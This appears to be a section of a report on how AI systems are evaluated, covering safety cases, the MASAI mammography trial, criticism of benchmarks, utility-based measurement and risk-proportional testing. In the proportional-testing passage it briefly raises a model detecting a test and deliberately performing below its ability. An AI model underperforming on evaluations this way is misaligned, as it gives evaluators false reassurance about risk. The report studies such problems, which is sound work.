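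In its safety case, the clinic might claim that the system is acceptably safe for sorting typed letters when a doctor reviews its output. The clinic would have to show that the system catches enough emergencies, that it still does so on live letters, that the doctor corrects enough of the misses, and that someone would notice a decline. Setting out these steps shows which ones lack evidence. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British example in which researchers ran an X-ray system silently, then used the findings to prepare a safety case.

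### Breast screening from old mammograms to a randomised trial

Breast screening is one of the few uses of AI with evidence at nearly every stage. Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas. Early studies found that it detected cancer about as well as radiologists. But 25 to 42 per cent of the cases in those studies had cancer, compared with an expected 0.5 to 0.8 per cent in real screening (*AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening*).

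The next studies used more realistic data to estimate what the software might add. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran Transpara on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. In 83 cases, the software gave its highest score and marked the right place, and radiologists could see at least faint signs of the cancer in hindsight. Catching all 83 at screening would have reduced interval cancers by 19.3 per cent. Lång and colleagues called this a theoretical estimate, since a radiologist may dismiss a correct mark.

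Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, tested version 1.7 of the AI software on 257,671 Danish mammograms. With its threshold set to match the first radiologist's specificity, the software alone caught 58.6 per cent of cancers, compared with 63.7 per cent for the radiologist. In Denmark, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. When the researchers simulated replacing the first radiologist with the software, the whole process caught 74.6 per cent of cancers, about the same as the 73.9 per cent caught without AI. The simulation reused the second radiologist's original decisions, so it couldn't show whether working with AI would have changed them.

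The Swedish trial MASAI could show this, because radiologists used the AI while screening real patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with the same version of Transpara. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's marks. An interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found no sign that screening with AI detected fewer cancers, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

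Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues reported the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The table combines these results with the raw counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and the workload data from EMJ's *AI Boosts Cancer Detection in Swedish Mammography Trial*.

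| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial mainly tested whether screening with AI would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept an increase of no more than 20 per cent. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI-supported screening therefore passed, but the trial did not prove that it reduces interval cancers. ecancer nevertheless reported that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12 per cent.

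A trial with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction of that size would be hard to run because it would need well over half a million women in each group, about eleven times as many as in each MASAI group.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it partly reflects how the trial counted cancers:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

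Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the two-year follow-up or never caused symptoms. If the AI group had had the same total as the other group, 355 cancers, its 82 interval cancers would have meant a sensitivity of 77 per cent. Later screening rounds should help show how much the women gained from earlier detection.

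The MASAI trial supported the most important benchmark result. The Danish simulation suggested that AI could take over some of the reading without loss of accuracy, and in MASAI radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with no loss that the trial could detect. The hoped-for fall in interval cancers remains unproven, since the trial's confidence interval includes both the predicted 19 per cent reduction and no reduction at all. Unlike in the simulation, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial's success doesn't show that the software could work alone.

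The evidence comes from one country, one AI system (Transpara), one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It also took almost five years to collect. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and Transpara has changed.

A benchmark is useful again here, to compare the new version with the one in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. Both versions gave it to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. This suggests that the update did not harm detection, but it does not show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

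### Repair, replace or scale the tests

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has focused on making benchmarks more trustworthy. There, Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and grouped the criticisms of benchmarks into nine categories, including poor documentation, gaming, commercial pressure and unforeseen risks. One of the reviewed studies found that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks provided scripts for replicating their results.

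Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are currently unsuited to being the only or main source of the assurances policymakers want. They call for standard methods of judging which benchmarks to trust, and say that citation counts are a poor guide. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025) lists improvements, including clear documentation, well-defined tasks, regular updates, and reporting of errors and unintended consequences.

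The review deliberately collected papers that criticise benchmarks, so it can't show what share of benchmarks are bad. Repairing benchmarks would probably cost less than the other proposed changes, because many developers can share one improved test. But the repairs would have to be repeated as test questions leak and models improve. Some benchmark frameworks already take weeks or months to run, and new models may come out in the meantime. Better tests would help most with rejecting, comparing and rechecking systems, but even a perfect set of old mammograms could not have shown how radiologists would work with AI.

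Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, want evaluation to centre on what a system does for its users. They define utility as:

utility = what a person can do after using the system − what the person could do before

For short-term help, a person's performance with the AI can instead be compared with what they could do without it at the same time. Mondal and Bhardwaj want separate results for each group of users and measurements over time, including how well people work once the AI is taken away. In their invented example, a coding assistant passes 89 per cent of its programming tests and speeds up work by 32 per cent. On closer study, its utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers, because their skills decline, and −0.5 for security review. If the company had relied on the benchmark alone, it would have given the assistant to all 5,000 engineers.

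The evidence is 28 cases in which good scores hid problems, including the Epic sepsis model. The cases were chosen from the literature because they illustrate a gap, so they can't show how often benchmarks mislead. MASAI, in which the promise mostly held, is not among them. Some cases are plausible worries rather than measured failures, such as the suggestion that AI-written summaries weaken students' memory.

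Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that measuring utility is expensive, but argue that the cost should be weighed against the harm that measurement prevents. They propose simulated users that could estimate long-term effects in days. The Oxford medical study, however, found that simulated patients behaved quite differently from real ones. Mondal and Bhardwaj would allow simulators only after checking them against data from real use, so the first study of each kind would still take months or years. They would keep benchmarks for quick, low-stakes comparisons, and consider them necessary but not sufficient where the consequences are serious.

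Utility is also an awkward measure of misuse. A chatbot that helps someone make a poison increases that user's abilities, but the harm falls on other people. An evaluator could count the victims as another affected group, but couldn't run a trial to measure how many people were poisoned.

Mougan and colleagues propose that the amount of testing should depend on the risk. They start from the principle of proportionality in EU law, which requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. A test is suitable if it provides enough information about a specific risk, necessary if no cheaper or less intrusive test would be at least as informative, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its value.

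Evaluators would begin with cheap tests and move to harder ones if the results were unclear or worrying. For a model that might help criminals find software flaws, they could start with HonestCyberEval, which is quick to set up. They might then use BountyBench, which is closer to the work of security experts but requires several connected systems. CyberGym covers more flaws and gives more statistical certainty, but appears to be the most expensive of the three. Mougan and colleagues suggest continuing until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

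This approach costs little for a model that clearly fails the easy tests, but the cost and delay for a dangerous one are hard to predict. It also relies on the cheap test, which could give false reassurance if a model detected the test and performed below its ability. Mougan and colleagues, some of whom work at the EU's AI Office but write in a personal capacity, leave the central measurement problem open. There is no agreed way to measure how much information a test provides or to decide how much burden that information justifies.

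The proposals conflict most over systems that change faster than anyone can measure their effects. If regulators had required a trial like MASAI before any use of AI in screening, women would have waited almost five years for a method that finds more cancers. A lighter requirement would have been enough for Transpara, but it might also have allowed the first version of the Toronto kidney model, which scored 0.90 on its held-out test and then flagged every new patient.
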